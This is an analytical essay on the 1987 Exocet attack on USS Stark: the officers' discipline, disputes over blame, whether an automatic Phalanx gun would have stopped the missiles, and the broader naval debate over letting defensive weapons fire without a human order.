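Sharp's team recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The two officers faced charges of dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness, and Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, had to decide how to proceed. In July he held an admiral's mast, a hearing at which a senior officer can impose punishment without a trial. Brindel and Moncrief waived their right to a court-martial and accepted in writing that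 they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

| Officer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Captain Brindel | Letter of reprimand; asked to retire, at the lower rank of commander |
| Lieutenant Moncrief | Letter of reprimand; resigned after about eight years, with no pension |
| Lieutenant Commander Gajan | Kelso passed his case to the commander of the fleet's surface ships |

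Brindel lost his rank because an officer needed three years as a captain to retire as one, and he had been a captain only since January. Officials estimated that this would cost him more than $100,000 in pension over his lifetime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*. They said Kelso had sent Gajan's case to a lower level because he considered Gajan less culpable. Gajan and Moncrief had both received the Navy and Marine Corps Medal for their part in saving the ship, which the Navy presented on 30 May, during the hearings at which both men were parties.

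Kelso published his reasons, which was unusual. He called the Iraqi attack the direct cause of the deaths. He said the ship's readiness had been unsatisfactory, but the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had considered unlikely to be hostile. He also said that both officers had made heroic efforts to save the ship, and that long trials would have added to the families' grief and strained the crew.

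The Navy settled who was accountable without testing the evidence in court. A trial would have let the officers' lawyers question witnesses from the Middle East Force about what the force had expected of its captains. Without one, the two men no longer faced a possible conviction, and the Navy avoided a public dispute about its own part in the disaster. Kelso did not mention this benefit to the Navy in his published reasons.

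Brindel disputed the official explanation in a letter to two defence newspapers that autumn. He admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the ship's radars and electronics for its failure to defend itself. Sharp, however, had already concluded that the combat system was adequate.

### Was the command climate to blame?

The main alternative to individual negligence is that the officers behaved as the Navy had taught them to. The U.S. Naval Institute article of May 1988 develops this argument most fully. It clears the ship, its weapons and its crew of blame and considers whether the fault lay with Brindel, Moncrief, the commander of the Middle East Force or an attitude shared throughout the force. It finds a broader cause in how the Navy selects and trains officers in peacetime. The article argues that the Navy then needs officers who can support delicate diplomacy, so it tends to pass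 over aggressive ones for major commands, and that officers selected and trained this way can't suddenly develop wartime instincts.

The article cites the night battle of Savo Island in August 1942 as a precedent. There, the American destroyer Blue failed to notice a Japanese force passing within 10,000 yards. This example also weakens the argument, because the United States had been at war for nine months, so a watch can be unready in wartime too. The article says that a navy needs time to adjust to war and that this took months in the Pacific, but "months" is too vague to test the theory.

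Brindel later described pressure to show restraint. In July 1988, the day after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, he told the Miami Herald that an American warship had nearly done the same a few years earlier. He said senior defence officials had stressed this near-disaster to every captain in the Gulf and urged extreme restraint. The Navy could not immediately confirm the earlier incident. According to the story, which Time reprinted, this was why he had not shot at the Iraqi aircraft. But Brindel was in his cabin and did not know the aircraft was close, so he never had to decide whether to shoot.

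Complacency about Iraq explains some of the watch's lapses better than a policy of restraint does. Restraint could explain why a watch hesitated to shoot, or even to lock a fire-control radar on to a friendly country's aircraft. It can't explain why Moncrief held back a routine radio message, which could have harmed nobody and might have prevented the attack, why nobody was at the weapons console, or why the watch failed to notice that the aircraft had turned.

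Such complacency extended beyond Stark. Aspin said such an incident was bound to happen because American officials assumed the Iraqis would leave American ships alone. The radio record gives him some support. At about 20:58 the staff of the Middle East Force asked all its ships for data on the "current Iraqi ship attack profile", and a few minutes later they checked that Stark was tracking the aircraft. The legible parts of the U.S. Navy record contain no instruction from the staff to warn the pilot. They may reasonably have expected Stark to do that unprompted, but they were tracking the same flight and showed no more alarm than the frigate's watch.

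Other crews in the same force still did better. The House staff cited the destroyer Coontz as an example of the right response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff heard of an almost identical flight towards an American frigate two days before the attack, in about the same place. That ship's warnings worked and the Iraqi pilot flew on. The Senate staff's account is second-hand, but together the two episodes suggest that the attitudes of the force made a mistake more likely without making it inevitable.

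Jeffrey Levinson and Randy Edwards's book *Missile Inbound* gives figures for Iraq's air attacks on shipping similar to those in *Proceedings*, and these also count against the officers. The naval blogger ComNavOps (2014), in a post of the same name recommending the book, argues that Stark's commanders therefore had every reason to expect danger. Those who had sent the ship there and continued to treat Iraq as friendly had access to the same figures.

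### Was the policy to blame?

A week after the attack, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) urged Congress to ask why the ship was in the Gulf before questioning what Brindel and his crew had done. It pointed out that the United States got only about 13 per cent of its imported oil from the Gulf, and that the allies who needed that oil more were not risking their own sailors.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff made a much longer case against the policy in November 1987. They argued that American forces had become, in effect, hostages to Iraq's war policy. Iraq chose when to attack shipping, and the more it attacked, the more likely Iran was to retaliate against the Americans, whom it saw as Iraq's allies. The staff also rejected all three of the administration's reasons for the deployment:

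- **The flow of oil** was not in serious danger, because Gulf producers were moving more of it by pipeline.
- **Soviet influence** had little chance of growing among Arab states that deeply distrusted Moscow.
- **Freedom of navigation** was under threat from Iran mainly because Iraq kept attacking Iranian shipping.

This criticism is only loosely connected to Stark. Much of it concerns the escort of Kuwaiti tankers, which began two months after the attack, and the staff feared Iran most. They gave Stark less than a page, in an appendix. There they repeated Navy officials' claim that the ship had no reason to expect an attack, although the Middle East Force had warned Stark about indiscriminate attack the day before. They also made the crew look better than they were by placing the missile launch after Stark's two radio calls. Sharp's more reliable timeline puts the first missile before either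 call.

The report was not a committee position paper, and an aide to the Republican senator Richard Lugar called it "a highly partisan attack", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Report Says U.S. Can Be Drawn Into War*. Even if the report was partisan, its argument could still be right, and the policy does help to explain why an American frigate was within range of Iraqi pilots who fired without looking. But the government's decision to accept that risk does little to excuse Stark's officers, because it gave them more reason to be ready.

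The Navy never answered these arguments in a single document, but its answer can be pieced together. Sharp held that Stark had the authority and the means to defend itself, and Trost endorsed an investigation that concentrated on the ship. Kelso conceded that the Navy had not expected an attack from Iraq, and treated this as a reason for lighter punishment. His position seems fair to Stark's officers, but it leaves the responsibility of their superiors unresolved, since every officer whose punishment the Navy announced had served on the ship.

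### Did any inquiry recommend automatic fire?

None of the published conclusions recommends letting Phalanx or any other weapon fire without a human order. Rogers's task was to work out safer procedures with Iraq, and Goodrich's panel dealt with fire, flooding and ship design. The House staff wanted an earlier warning and a turn to bring the ship's weapons to bear.

Sharp came closest to addressing automatic fire when he recorded, in his findings of fact, that neither Moncrief nor the senior fire-control technician had put Phalanx into "AAW Manual". He was therefore comparing the crew's conduct with a manual standard, under which a person still orders the gun to fire. The recommendations reported in October 1987 concerned firefighting equipment and communications. The U.S. Navy has blacked out others, which could include one on automatic fire.

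A few days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that Stark normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, the Los Angeles Times reported. He also said that the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, but Sharp's findings contradict this. None of the published criticism of Brindel concerns his preference for manual.

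The suggestion that Moncrief should have used automatic mode comes from the *Proceedings* article, which was one commentator's judgement a year after the attack. The article argues that when the aircraft turned towards the ship, he should have locked on a fire-control radar, changed course and put Phalanx on automatic. An officer would still have decided when to switch the gun over.

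## Would an automatic Phalanx have stopped the missiles?

In automatic mode, Phalanx would have had a fair chance of stopping at least one of the missiles, but the public evidence does not show that it would have stopped both. The gun had an unrepaired fault, and the missiles came in near the edge of the area it could fire into. Public records of its early tests do not give a hit rate against targets of this kind. The evidence is much clearer that the crew had time to do more than they did. They needed an automatic system only for about the last five seconds of each missile's flight.

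### How much time the crew had

The pilot fired from 22.5 and then 15.5 nautical miles (41.7 and 28.7 km), according to a second U.S. Naval Institute article on the attack. At 300 metres per second, a round figure for a missile flying just below the speed of sound, the first missile would have taken 139 seconds to arrive and the second 96. Rear Admiral Rogers's team found that the launches were 70 seconds apart, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the hits should have come 27 seconds apart. The team put the gap at 25 seconds and Rear Admiral Sharp's investigators put it at 20 to 30, so the reported distances and times are consistent.

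In early accounts, the crew had much less time. In the first week the Pentagon said the pilot had fired from 11 to 12 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. That would have left little more than a minute, which helps explain why several officials said at the time that the crew could have done almost nothing.

The ship's radars could not have followed the missile for the whole of its flight, because a missile just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The usual approximation for the distance at which it comes into view is:

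d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar antenna and the missile in metres. The factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. Stark's lookout saw a missile about 15 feet (4.6 metres) above the water. Assuming the antenna was 20 metres high, the missile would have come into the radar's view about 27 km away, or 90 seconds before impact. An antenna half as high would still have given more than 70 seconds. These figures are upper limits for a missile already flying low, since a radar may not pick out such a small target as soon as it clears the horizon.

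| Time before the first hit | Event | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 minutes | The aircraft turns towards Stark | Radio the pilot, wait for an answer and warn him again; lock on; turn the ship; prepare every weapon |
| 140 seconds | The pilot fires the first missile | Turn; arm and fire chaff; switch Phalanx to automatic |
| About 90 seconds | The missile clears the radar horizon | The same, if somebody acts at once |
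| 70 seconds | The pilot fires the second missile | Arm chaff with about 25 seconds to spare; turn part of the way |
| 45 seconds | The first missile is about 13.5 km away | Send a sailor to arm the chaff, at the last possible moment |
| 5 seconds | The missile comes within Phalanx's range | Fire Phalanx by hand, if an operator is already at the panel |

Other figures for Phalanx's range also leave about five seconds to shoot. For example, *USS Stark Lessons* (2025), a Navy Matters blog post drawn mainly from the book *Missile Inbound*, gives the range as 1,500 yards. An operator already watching the panel could have pressed the button in those five seconds, but could not also have asked an officer for permission and waited for the answer.

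People could comfortably have made every other decision in time if they had acted before or soon after the first launch. But Stark locked on to the aircraft only once, about five seconds before the first hit, according to Rogers's team. The missile was then just coming within range of the Phalanx gun, which nobody had switched on to fire.

### Was Phalanx off, in standby or in manual?

Published accounts disagree about how Phalanx was set. Thompson's *Frigate's weapons turned off?* reports that a Navy spokesman said two days after the attack that the ship's weapons had probably been off. Captain Brindel said the crew were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic. The U.S. Naval Institute article of May 1988 describes the gun as "turned off" in one passage and in standby in another. Navy Matters says it was in standby, but then reports officers' testimony that they had left it in manual.

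Standby, the setting Sharp's team found, is the best-supported answer, because the team had technical experts to help establish which modes the ship's systems were in. The spokesman who suggested the weapons were off spoke the day before the team reached Bahrain. He was roughly right about the effect, because a gun in standby cannot fire. Brindel may have been describing the ship's usual practice rather than the setting that evening.

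If the gun was in standby, that may also explain why nobody had reported hearing an alarm. In the first week, officials told the Los Angeles Times that Phalanx would not have fired in manual mode but should have sounded an alarm, so investigators began by suspecting a malfunction. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, however, Phalanx searched for targets even in standby, and there was no sign that it detected the missiles. If that is right, a fault in its radar remains possible.

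### Was the gun in working order?

Five days after the attack, an unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times, "If they had flipped the switch to automatic, it would have worked," but added that this did not mean the gun was fully functional in every mode. Another official pointed out that the ship's readiness report for 17 May mentioned no problem with Phalanx, according to the paper's *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The readiness report is weak evidence that the gun worked, because the captain knew of a fault and had decided not to report it.

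The U.S. Navy's investigators blamed the intermittent test failures on a badly connected wire in the elevation resolver, a sensor that measures how far up or down the gun is pointing. Even a small error in this measurement could make the gun miss. An Exocet is about 35 centimetres across, and if the barrels point a tenth of a degree too high, the shots pass 1.7 metres above the aiming point at one kilometre. The legible findings do not give the size of the error, and an intermittent fault might not have occurred during the attack.

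The "battle short" setting that Brindel was relying on could have kept the gun running when it would otherwise have shut itself down, but it could not have corrected a false reading of the gun's elevation.

The overdue calibration firing adds to the doubt, because nobody aboard had fired the gun to check its accuracy in eight weeks. The U.S. Naval Institute article finds no evidence that Phalanx was out of action, and the gun's local controls were undamaged by the attack. Phalanx would probably have fired, but its accuracy that evening is unknown.

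### Could it have aimed at the missiles?

On frigates of Stark's class, Phalanx stands near the stern on the roof of the helicopter hangar, so the rest of the ship blocks part of its view forward. Sharp's team recorded that the missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, this is near the limit of the gun's firing arc, and the missiles might have flown along the edge of its blind zone.

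The missiles' angle of approach is uncertain. In its two radio calls, Stark told the pilot that the ship was on a bearing of 078 and then 076 degrees from him, which puts him on a bearing of about 257 degrees from the ship. Stark was heading 300 degrees, so he was about 43 degrees to the left of the bow. If the missiles came in along that line, Phalanx would have had a clearer shot than Sharp's figure suggests. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the gun could have fired at them.

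Turning the ship would have brought the missiles clearly into the Phalanx's view. A 60-degree turn to the right would have put missiles from Sharp's bearing directly off the port side. At an assumed rate of one degree per second, this would have taken a minute, but even 20 seconds of turning would have moved the missiles well away from the edge of the arc. The turn would have presented a larger target to the missiles' radars, but it would also have given the ship's weapons a much better view. Automatic mode would not have turned the ship, but Lieutenant Moncrief noticed the aircraft's change of course soon enough to order the turn himself.

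### Could it have hit both?

After engaging the first missile, Phalanx would have had another 15 to 25 seconds before the second came within range. That should have been enough, because the system searched for new targets automatically. It fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so in five seconds it could have fired about 250 rounds at each missile.

Public test results give little indication of how many of those rounds would have hit. In trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, Phalanx exceeded its maintenance and reliability specifications, according to a U.S. Navy fact file. This shows that the gun ran dependably, but not how often it hit its targets. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), a study by Congress's auditors, found that operational tests tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat. The finding was about military testing in general, but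 it is a reason not to assume that good trial results would have been repeated in the Gulf.

Three days before the attack, the Navy had held a more relevant trial off Puerto Rico, in which an Aegis cruiser and one of Stark's sister ships faced simulated Exocets. Later reports rated the Navy's defences as only "adequate" against the latest version of the missile, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. The Navy was confident that frigates of this class could track missiles coming from a single direction, as the missiles did on 17 May, but sensors in the trial sometimes lost track of their targets. If the gun had lost a missile with five seconds left, it would have had almost no time to find it again.

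Suppose, for illustration, that Phalanx had a 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile. If the two attempts were independent, it would have had a 49 per cent chance of stopping both (0.7 × 0.7) and a 9 per cent chance of stopping neither (0.3 × 0.3). But they would not have been independent, because a faulty elevation reading or a blocked line of fire could have spoiled both. With the chance for each missile still at 70 per cent, Phalanx would therefore have been more likely to stop both or neither, and less likely to stop just one.

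Stopping one missile would still have helped, but a Phalanx hit might not have kept all of that missile's burning propellant out of the ship. When a missile breaks up 300 metres from a ship, many of the pieces keep flying towards it and are only about a second away. The House investigators' view that no action could have ruled out a hit is therefore reasonable, even for a crew that had set Phalanx to automatic.

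### Why nobody heard a missile alarm

The SLQ-32, the receiver that identifies foreign radars, should have warned the crew that a missile was coming. When it detected a hostile radar, it beeped and flashed a cue on the operator's screen. The main operator had turned off the sound. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he later said that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. A New York Times story that Stars and Stripes carried in June 1987 also reports that the frequent beeps bothered him, and that he was apparently not looking when the screen showed an incoming missile.

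The screen may have shown nothing. Neither of the two SLQ-32 operators saw a missile warning, and electronic warfare specialists insisted that the symbol for a missile is extremely hard to mistake. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the operator may have been distracted while answering Moncrief, or flawed software may have kept the set from identifying the missile. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993) makes an equipment failure more plausible. It found that the Navy had approved production of the SLQ-32 before correcting problems found in its first operational tests, and had put defective sets on ships. These findings concern the system in general, so they cannot show what happened on Stark's screen.

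Navy Matters argues that the crew did detect the first missile's homing radar but mistook it for the aircraft's, and that recognising it would have given them time to switch Phalanx to automatic. But that signal came at about 21:08, when the pilot was firing his second missile and had reason to be pointing his own radar at the ship, so the crew may well have identified it correctly.

Whichever explanation is right, turning off the sound removed a warning that did not depend on somebody watching the screen. It was also a predictable response to an alarm that sounded too often. The New York Times story treats this as a design problem, because manufacturers were building equipment too complex for its users. It cites Donn Starry, a retired general and executive at Ford's aerospace company, who criticised contractors for treating the user as an afterthought.

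Phalanx has its own radars, so in automatic mode it would not have needed the SLQ-32's alarm. But a crew can also switch off an automatic gun they find troublesome, and Brindel already preferred to keep Phalanx in manual mode.

### Would the other defences have worked?

Chaff had a large advantage over Phalanx because it did not have to hit anything. If Moncrief had sent a sailor to arm the launchers when the pilot fired his first missile, the chaff would have been ready about 95 seconds before impact. The sailor went about a minute later and finished seconds before the first hit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a full cloud would have formed within seconds and could have worked even very late. An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that there was not enough time for chaff, but he assumed a launch from 11 miles, about half the true distance.

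A later case gives some support to the more hopeful view. In April 1988, the Iranian patrol boat Joshan fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at the American cruiser USS Wainwright, which launched chaff. The missile missed, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits the chaff. Wainwright's crew were already in a battle and their captain ordered the chaff himself, so the episode is better evidence of what chaff can do than of how Stark's watch would have used it. Even so, chaff was probably Stark's best defence after the first launch, because it needed no accurate aim and the launchers had no known fault.

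Locking on with Stark's fire-control radar might have prevented the launch. The second U.S. Naval Institute article reports that the pilot assumed Stark was a tanker. Tankers do not have fire-control radars, so a lock-on would have shown him that he was wrong. If he was expecting an Iranian warship, a lock-on would have been less informative and might even have made him fire sooner. The May 1988 article therefore goes too far in claiming that he could not have ignored a lock-on, though it would at least have given him a reason to check.

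Stark had two fire-control radars. One, the combined antenna system, picked up the aircraft at about 21:07 but stayed in search mode. The other, STIR, was working but in standby. When an officer in the CIC finally ordered STIR to track the aircraft, he learned that it was in the radar's blind zone, according to Navy Matters. Brindel said that the officer did not know about the blind zone because the technician was not there to tell him. Turning the ship earlier could have brought the aircraft out of the blind zone and also resolved the doubt about Phalanx's firing arc.

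**The Standard missile** could have prevented the attack only if an officer had ordered the crew to shoot down the aircraft before the pilot fired. That would have been hard to justify in the two minutes between the aircraft's turn and the first launch, because nobody had yet warned the pilot by radio. If the watch had seen the first launch, they would have had clear grounds to shoot. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, they might then have had some chance of hitting the aircraft before it turned away. But to prevent the second launch, they would have had to lock on, fire and hit the aircraft within 70 seconds, and the first missile would still have been on its way.

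An official told the Los Angeles Times why the Navy prefers to attack the aircraft: "We do not want to fight a missile." That makes sense in a war, when a ship can shoot early, but in peacetime the ship may have to wait until it has only the missile to fight. Putting Phalanx in automatic would not have changed this, because the gun cannot hit an aircraft ten miles away.

### What the crew of Coontz did in the same position

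Three days before the attack, the crew of USS Coontz radioed an Iraqi pilot, turned broadside and readied their weapons and chaff. That encounter is the best evidence that Stark's crew could have managed the approach without automatic fire.

According to Navy Matters, the aircraft came within 39 nautical miles of Stark at about 21:04 on 17 May. Coontz's crew had acted at that distance. If Stark's crew had done the same, they would have started three minutes before the first launch and more than five minutes before the first hit, which was easily enough time for each of the steps Coontz took. Moncrief had an opportunity to act slightly earlier, when he held back the radio warning.

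Turning the ship would have given Phalanx and the fire-control radars a clear view, and arming the chaff launchers would have let the watch fire them as soon as anyone saw a missile. The pilot might have learned from an earlier radio call that he was approaching an American warship, though he reportedly did not hear the calls Stark eventually made.

But the destroyer never had to defend itself against a missile, so the encounter shows only that its crew had time to prepare, not that their preparations would have stopped an Exocet.

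### Which failures would automatic mode have avoided?

The answer depends on when the crew would have switched Phalanx to automatic mode. They could have left it in automatic all evening, or Moncrief could have ordered the change when he recognised a threat.

| What went wrong on 17 May | If Phalanx had been in automatic all evening | If Phalanx went to automatic only on Moncrief's order |
|---|---|---|
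| The operator left the CIC | The gun can still fire | Somebody else must change the setting |
| Nobody noticed the aircraft's turn for two minutes | The gun can still fire | The order comes late, but with about 140 seconds left |
| The crew had silenced the missile alarm, and the lookout's warning did not reach Moncrief | The gun relies on its own radars | The gun stays in standby unless the aircraft's turn is enough to alarm Moncrief |
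| The ship did not turn | The missiles stay near the edge of the firing arc | The same |
| Phalanx had a bad wire and was overdue for calibration | The gun may miss | The same |
| Nobody warned the pilot in time | He still fires | The same |

Leaving the gun in automatic all evening would have made up for most of the crew's lapses of attention, but not for poor maintenance, the ship's heading or the failure to warn the pilot. It would also have put other aircraft at risk the whole time.

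Switching Phalanx to automatic on Moncrief's order would have carried less of that risk but also helped less. When Moncrief did notice the aircraft's turn, none of his orders took Phalanx out of standby. An officer alert enough to order the switch in time would probably also have turned the ship and prepared the chaff.

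## How does the argument from Stark for automatic engagement run?

An automatic Phalanx could have helped Stark only in the last few seconds of each missile's flight. The argument that people build on the case is much wider. It treats Stark's watch as an example of how crews behave in peacetime, and concludes that a ship's last defence should not depend on them. Several naval officers have made parts of this argument since 1987. Put together, the parts run:

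1. A missile leaves its target little time to respond.
2. In peacetime a watch team expects peace, so it is slow to recognise an attack.
3. A defence that waits for an order may therefore never get one.
4. So officers should decide in advance what a weapon may fire at, and leave the firing to the machine.

The last step needs a further premise. A weapon that never waits will sometimes fire at something harmless, so an advocate must also show that these mistakes would cost less than the attacks a crew would fail to stop. Over a given period at sea, automatic fire is the better choice if

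p × g × L > m × C

Here p is the expected number of missile attacks, g is the extra chance that automatic fire stops one, and L is the loss when a missile hits. On the other side, m is the expected number of harmless craft the weapon would shoot down, and C is the loss from each one.

The attack on Stark gives a good estimate of L, since it killed 37 people and put a frigate out of service. It gives only a rough estimate of g, because the gun had an unrepaired fault and the missiles came in near the edge of its firing arc, and no estimate of m, because the gun never fired.

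The value of p depends on where a ship is. It was far higher in the central Gulf in 1987 than off the American coast, so a navy could sensibly use automatic fire in the Gulf and not near home. But then somebody has to judge when the danger is high enough, and according to the second premise, peacetime crews judge this badly. Stark's officers did not agree on the ship's state of readiness. A higher headquarters could make the choice instead, but the staff of the Middle East Force seemed no more alarmed that evening than Stark's watch was.

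### Which conclusion do the facts support?

People draw three conclusions from Stark, often in the same breath. They differ in what they would have changed on 17 May.

| Conclusion | What it would have changed | Support from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Crews should be readier | An earlier radio call, a turn, armed chaff, an operator at the Phalanx panel | Strong |
| Captains should be freer to shoot first | Very little, because nobody asked to shoot | Weak |
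| Weapons should fire without an order | Phalanx could have fired in the last five seconds | Partial |

The case for readier crews is strong because the crew of the destroyer Coontz had taken most of these steps three days earlier, under the same rules.

The facts give much less support to the idea that captains need more freedom. According to the Los Angeles Times, Captain Brindel told reporters that the rules then in effect treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly and allowed him to fire only at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. That was a real limit, but the crew never reached it. They did not use the milder measures that the rules plainly allowed, and no superior refused them permission to fire.

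The tactical case for shooting first comes from Wayne Hughes, a retired captain who studied the record of missile attacks on ships. Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer, summarises Hughes's findings in *Red Sky in Morning*, a War on the Rocks essay on faster missiles. Warships that did not defend themselves faced a 68 per cent chance of a hit, and a credible defence cut this to 26 per cent. If the two groups of ships were otherwise alike, defending prevented about 62 per cent of the hits that the defended ships would otherwise have taken (1 − 26/68). Hughes concluded that attacking effectively first matters most, and that a crew who cannot do so must defend the ship in time.

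Only the advice about defence applied to Stark, since the United States was not at war with Iraq. Hughes's figures, as Hilger gives them, also don't separate automatic defences from those that people ordered, so they are a reason to have a working defence, whether a person or a machine fires it.

The attack only partly supports automatic fire. The watch failed in the way the third premise predicts, because nobody ordered Phalanx to engage, and a gun already in automatic would not have needed the order. But lack of time, the reason given in the first premise, does not explain why the crew were unprepared, since they had known about the aircraft for about an hour. Time would have been short only in the last few seconds.

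### Readiness was a problem before missiles

The *Proceedings* article of May 1988 argues for readiness. It says that there "are really two U. S. navies—one for peace and one for war" and that the difference between them is mental. The U.S. Naval Institute article compares Lieutenant Moncrief with Commodore James Barron, who was aboard the American frigate Chesapeake in 1807 when the British warship Leopard came alongside. Barron had not cleared the decks for action, just as Moncrief had not put Phalanx on automatic or sounded general quarters.

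In this comparison, automatic mode is part of a ready officer's preparations, like clearing the decks. Using a machine to make up for an unready officer would be a different proposal.

Lieutenant John Miller, who served as a fire control officer, develops the same comparison in *There Are No Benign Operations* (Miller, 2017), an essay that the Navy's history office has republished. He compares Stark with Chesapeake and the gunboat Panay, which Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. All three were neutral American ships doing routine work near a war between other countries when they were attacked.

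On Chesapeake, stores and baggage littered the gun decks. The crew had never practised with the guns under their captain, and had not filled enough powder horns. When the British opened fire, the gunners did not know where the matches were and had to fetch a burning coal from the galley. They fired one salvo, after the ship had surrendered.

Panay's crew had not exercised their guns since Japan invaded China that July. Neither of the men in charge of the two 3-inch guns had ever fired one. Shelling had driven the gunboat upriver the day before, and armed Japanese troops had boarded it on the morning of the attack. Its captain still authorised a holiday routine, and the 3-inch guns stayed unloaded throughout.

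Miller similarly argues that Stark's officers and crew set up their equipment for peacetime because they did not understand how dangerous the area was.

Miller's history supports the argument's second premise but makes the first look less important. Leopard was a sailing ship, and its captain sent a messenger to Chesapeake with a written demand before he fired. Chesapeake's officers had far more time than Stark's, but they still were not ready. If crews fail even when the attacker is slow, the speed of an attack cannot be the only reason they fail.

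Automation would also have prevented only some of these failures. A crew must still load and test an automatic gun and repair its wiring, and Stark's crew had neglected the testing and repairs. Miller, who does not call for automatic fire, wants commanders to ask questions such as when the crew last exercised the guns, and petty officers to understand both the threat and their own equipment.

His sample is small, as he acknowledges, and he chose three ships that failed. He treats the destroyer USS Mason, whose crew successfully defended it against missiles from Yemen in October 2016, as an exception. Four cases picked from more than two centuries cannot show how often a peacetime crew will be unready, but they do show that the problem existed before Brindel.

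### Faster missiles strengthen the case

Hilger puts more weight on speed, arguing that people "simply cannot cope with the speed of future naval combat". He writes that a Russian Kalibr missile, which accelerates to three times the speed of sound (Mach 3) as it approaches its target, could cover 20 nautical miles in 45 seconds, compared with about two minutes for the Exocets. He also mentions Zircon, a missile that Russia says can reach Mach 8.

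At Mach 3, or roughly 1,000 metres per second, a sea-skimming missile would have reached Stark 27 seconds after clearing the ship's radar horizon, instead of 90. It would have crossed Phalanx's effective range in about a second and a half, instead of five. No operator could see a "recommend fire" signal, decide and press a button in a second and a half.

But automatic mode would not fully solve this problem either. At its 1987 rate of fire, Phalanx could fire about 75 rounds in a second and a half, compared with 250 against an Exocet. Faster missiles therefore strengthen the argument for firing without a human order, but they also weaken the case for relying on Phalanx.

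Hilger's reading of Stark is less convincing than his point about speed. He describes the watch as a ready, well-trained team that failed to fire despite clear signs of an attack. His argument depends on this description, because if even a good team fails, better training will not be enough. But the Navy's investigators found that Stark's readiness for air defence had disintegrated, which makes the ship a poor example of a capable crew overwhelmed by speed.

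He supports his view with S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* (1947), in which Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of the men in even the best American infantry companies fired their weapons in combat. The comparison is loose because Marshall's riflemen knew they were in a battle, while Stark's watch did not realise it until the first missile was in the air.

Hilger wants the Navy to pair its crews with artificial intelligence, not simply to give them weapons that fire by themselves. This would include software trained on past traffic that could recognise an unusual flight. He believes such analysis would have helped Stark identify the Mirage's attack profile. But the watch had already heard Coontz describe it as one. They needed to take his description seriously, and hearing it from another source might or might not have persuaded them to.

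### Peacetime settings and trust in the machine

Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, raises the same concern about time more formally in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College. She argues that policy-makers who insist on human judgment have made "outdated assumptions about the availability of time" and take for granted that a person's judgment is better than a machine's.

Montgomery opens with an imagined attack on the destroyer USS Nitze, which is sailing near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea at dusk. Its Aegis system could engage missiles by itself, but the captain has set it to wait for an operator's permission, as the Navy's usual peacetime practice requires. The crew sound the call to battle stations less than five seconds before the missiles strike, and the ship's interceptors have only just begun to climb.

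This story illustrates the problem clearly, but it isn't evidence of how a real crew would perform, because Montgomery wrote the delay into it. Her more useful point is that the problem lies in the ship's settings as well as in the crew's expectations. She argues that sailors learn in peacetime to trust people over the machine, but in war their survival may depend on trusting the machine. Ships on patrol near a hostile power are somewhere between peace and war, and may have no time to switch to a wartime footing.

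Montgomery also takes seriously crews' reasons for holding back. Officers she interviewed believed that a decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer. They did not trust Aegis to meet their standard unaided, though nobody had defined that standard. She therefore argues that the Navy must first make automatic systems predictable and their decisions traceable. A crew that distrusts an automatic mode will leave it off, as Brindel did with Phalanx.

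### Would an automatic Phalanx shoot at harmless aircraft?

Brindel kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His objection concerns the missing premise about how much harm mistakes would do. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, so Phalanx would have had many opportunities to fire on one by mistake.

The gun's short range limits the danger to harmless aircraft. Before the Iraqi aircraft turned, it was on course to pass about 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) from Stark, five times Phalanx's effective range. If it had been harmless and had kept to that course, an automatic Phalanx could not have hit it. The aircraft at risk were those that flew fast, low and almost directly at the ship, and a pilot who does that near a war zone is already taking a serious risk.

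Friendly aircraft are the harder case, because they may have good reasons to come close. The crew can warn the pilots away only if someone on board is tracking both the aircraft and the gun's setting. In automatic mode, the crew no longer has to order the gun to fire, but it does have to do this tracking.

The usual reply to Brindel is that a crew can narrow the criteria for firing. Montgomery describes how this works in Aegis. Before a deployment, the crew write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the contacts on the ship's radar. A rule can refer to a contact's distance, height, course and speed, to whether it is approaching, and to how it answers an electronic request to identify itself as a friend. The crew might, for example, let the system fire only at something that is:

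- within a set distance and closing
- faster than 250 metres per second
- less than 15 metres above the sea
- not answering as a friend

An Exocet flying about 5 metres above the water, like the one Stark's lookout saw, would meet these conditions. Almost any aircraft would fail the height condition, but so would a missile that climbs and then dives on the ship. Narrower criteria reduce the number of mistaken shots (m), but they can also reduce the chance of stopping a real attack (g), so they do not necessarily make the inequality easier to satisfy.

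More rules also make a system harder to understand. Montgomery traces much of the officers' distrust to uncertainty about how the doctrine statements would interact. Even a tightly written rule can fail if its measurements are wrong, and the officers knew that a radar near a coast can show contacts that don't exist and miss others that do.

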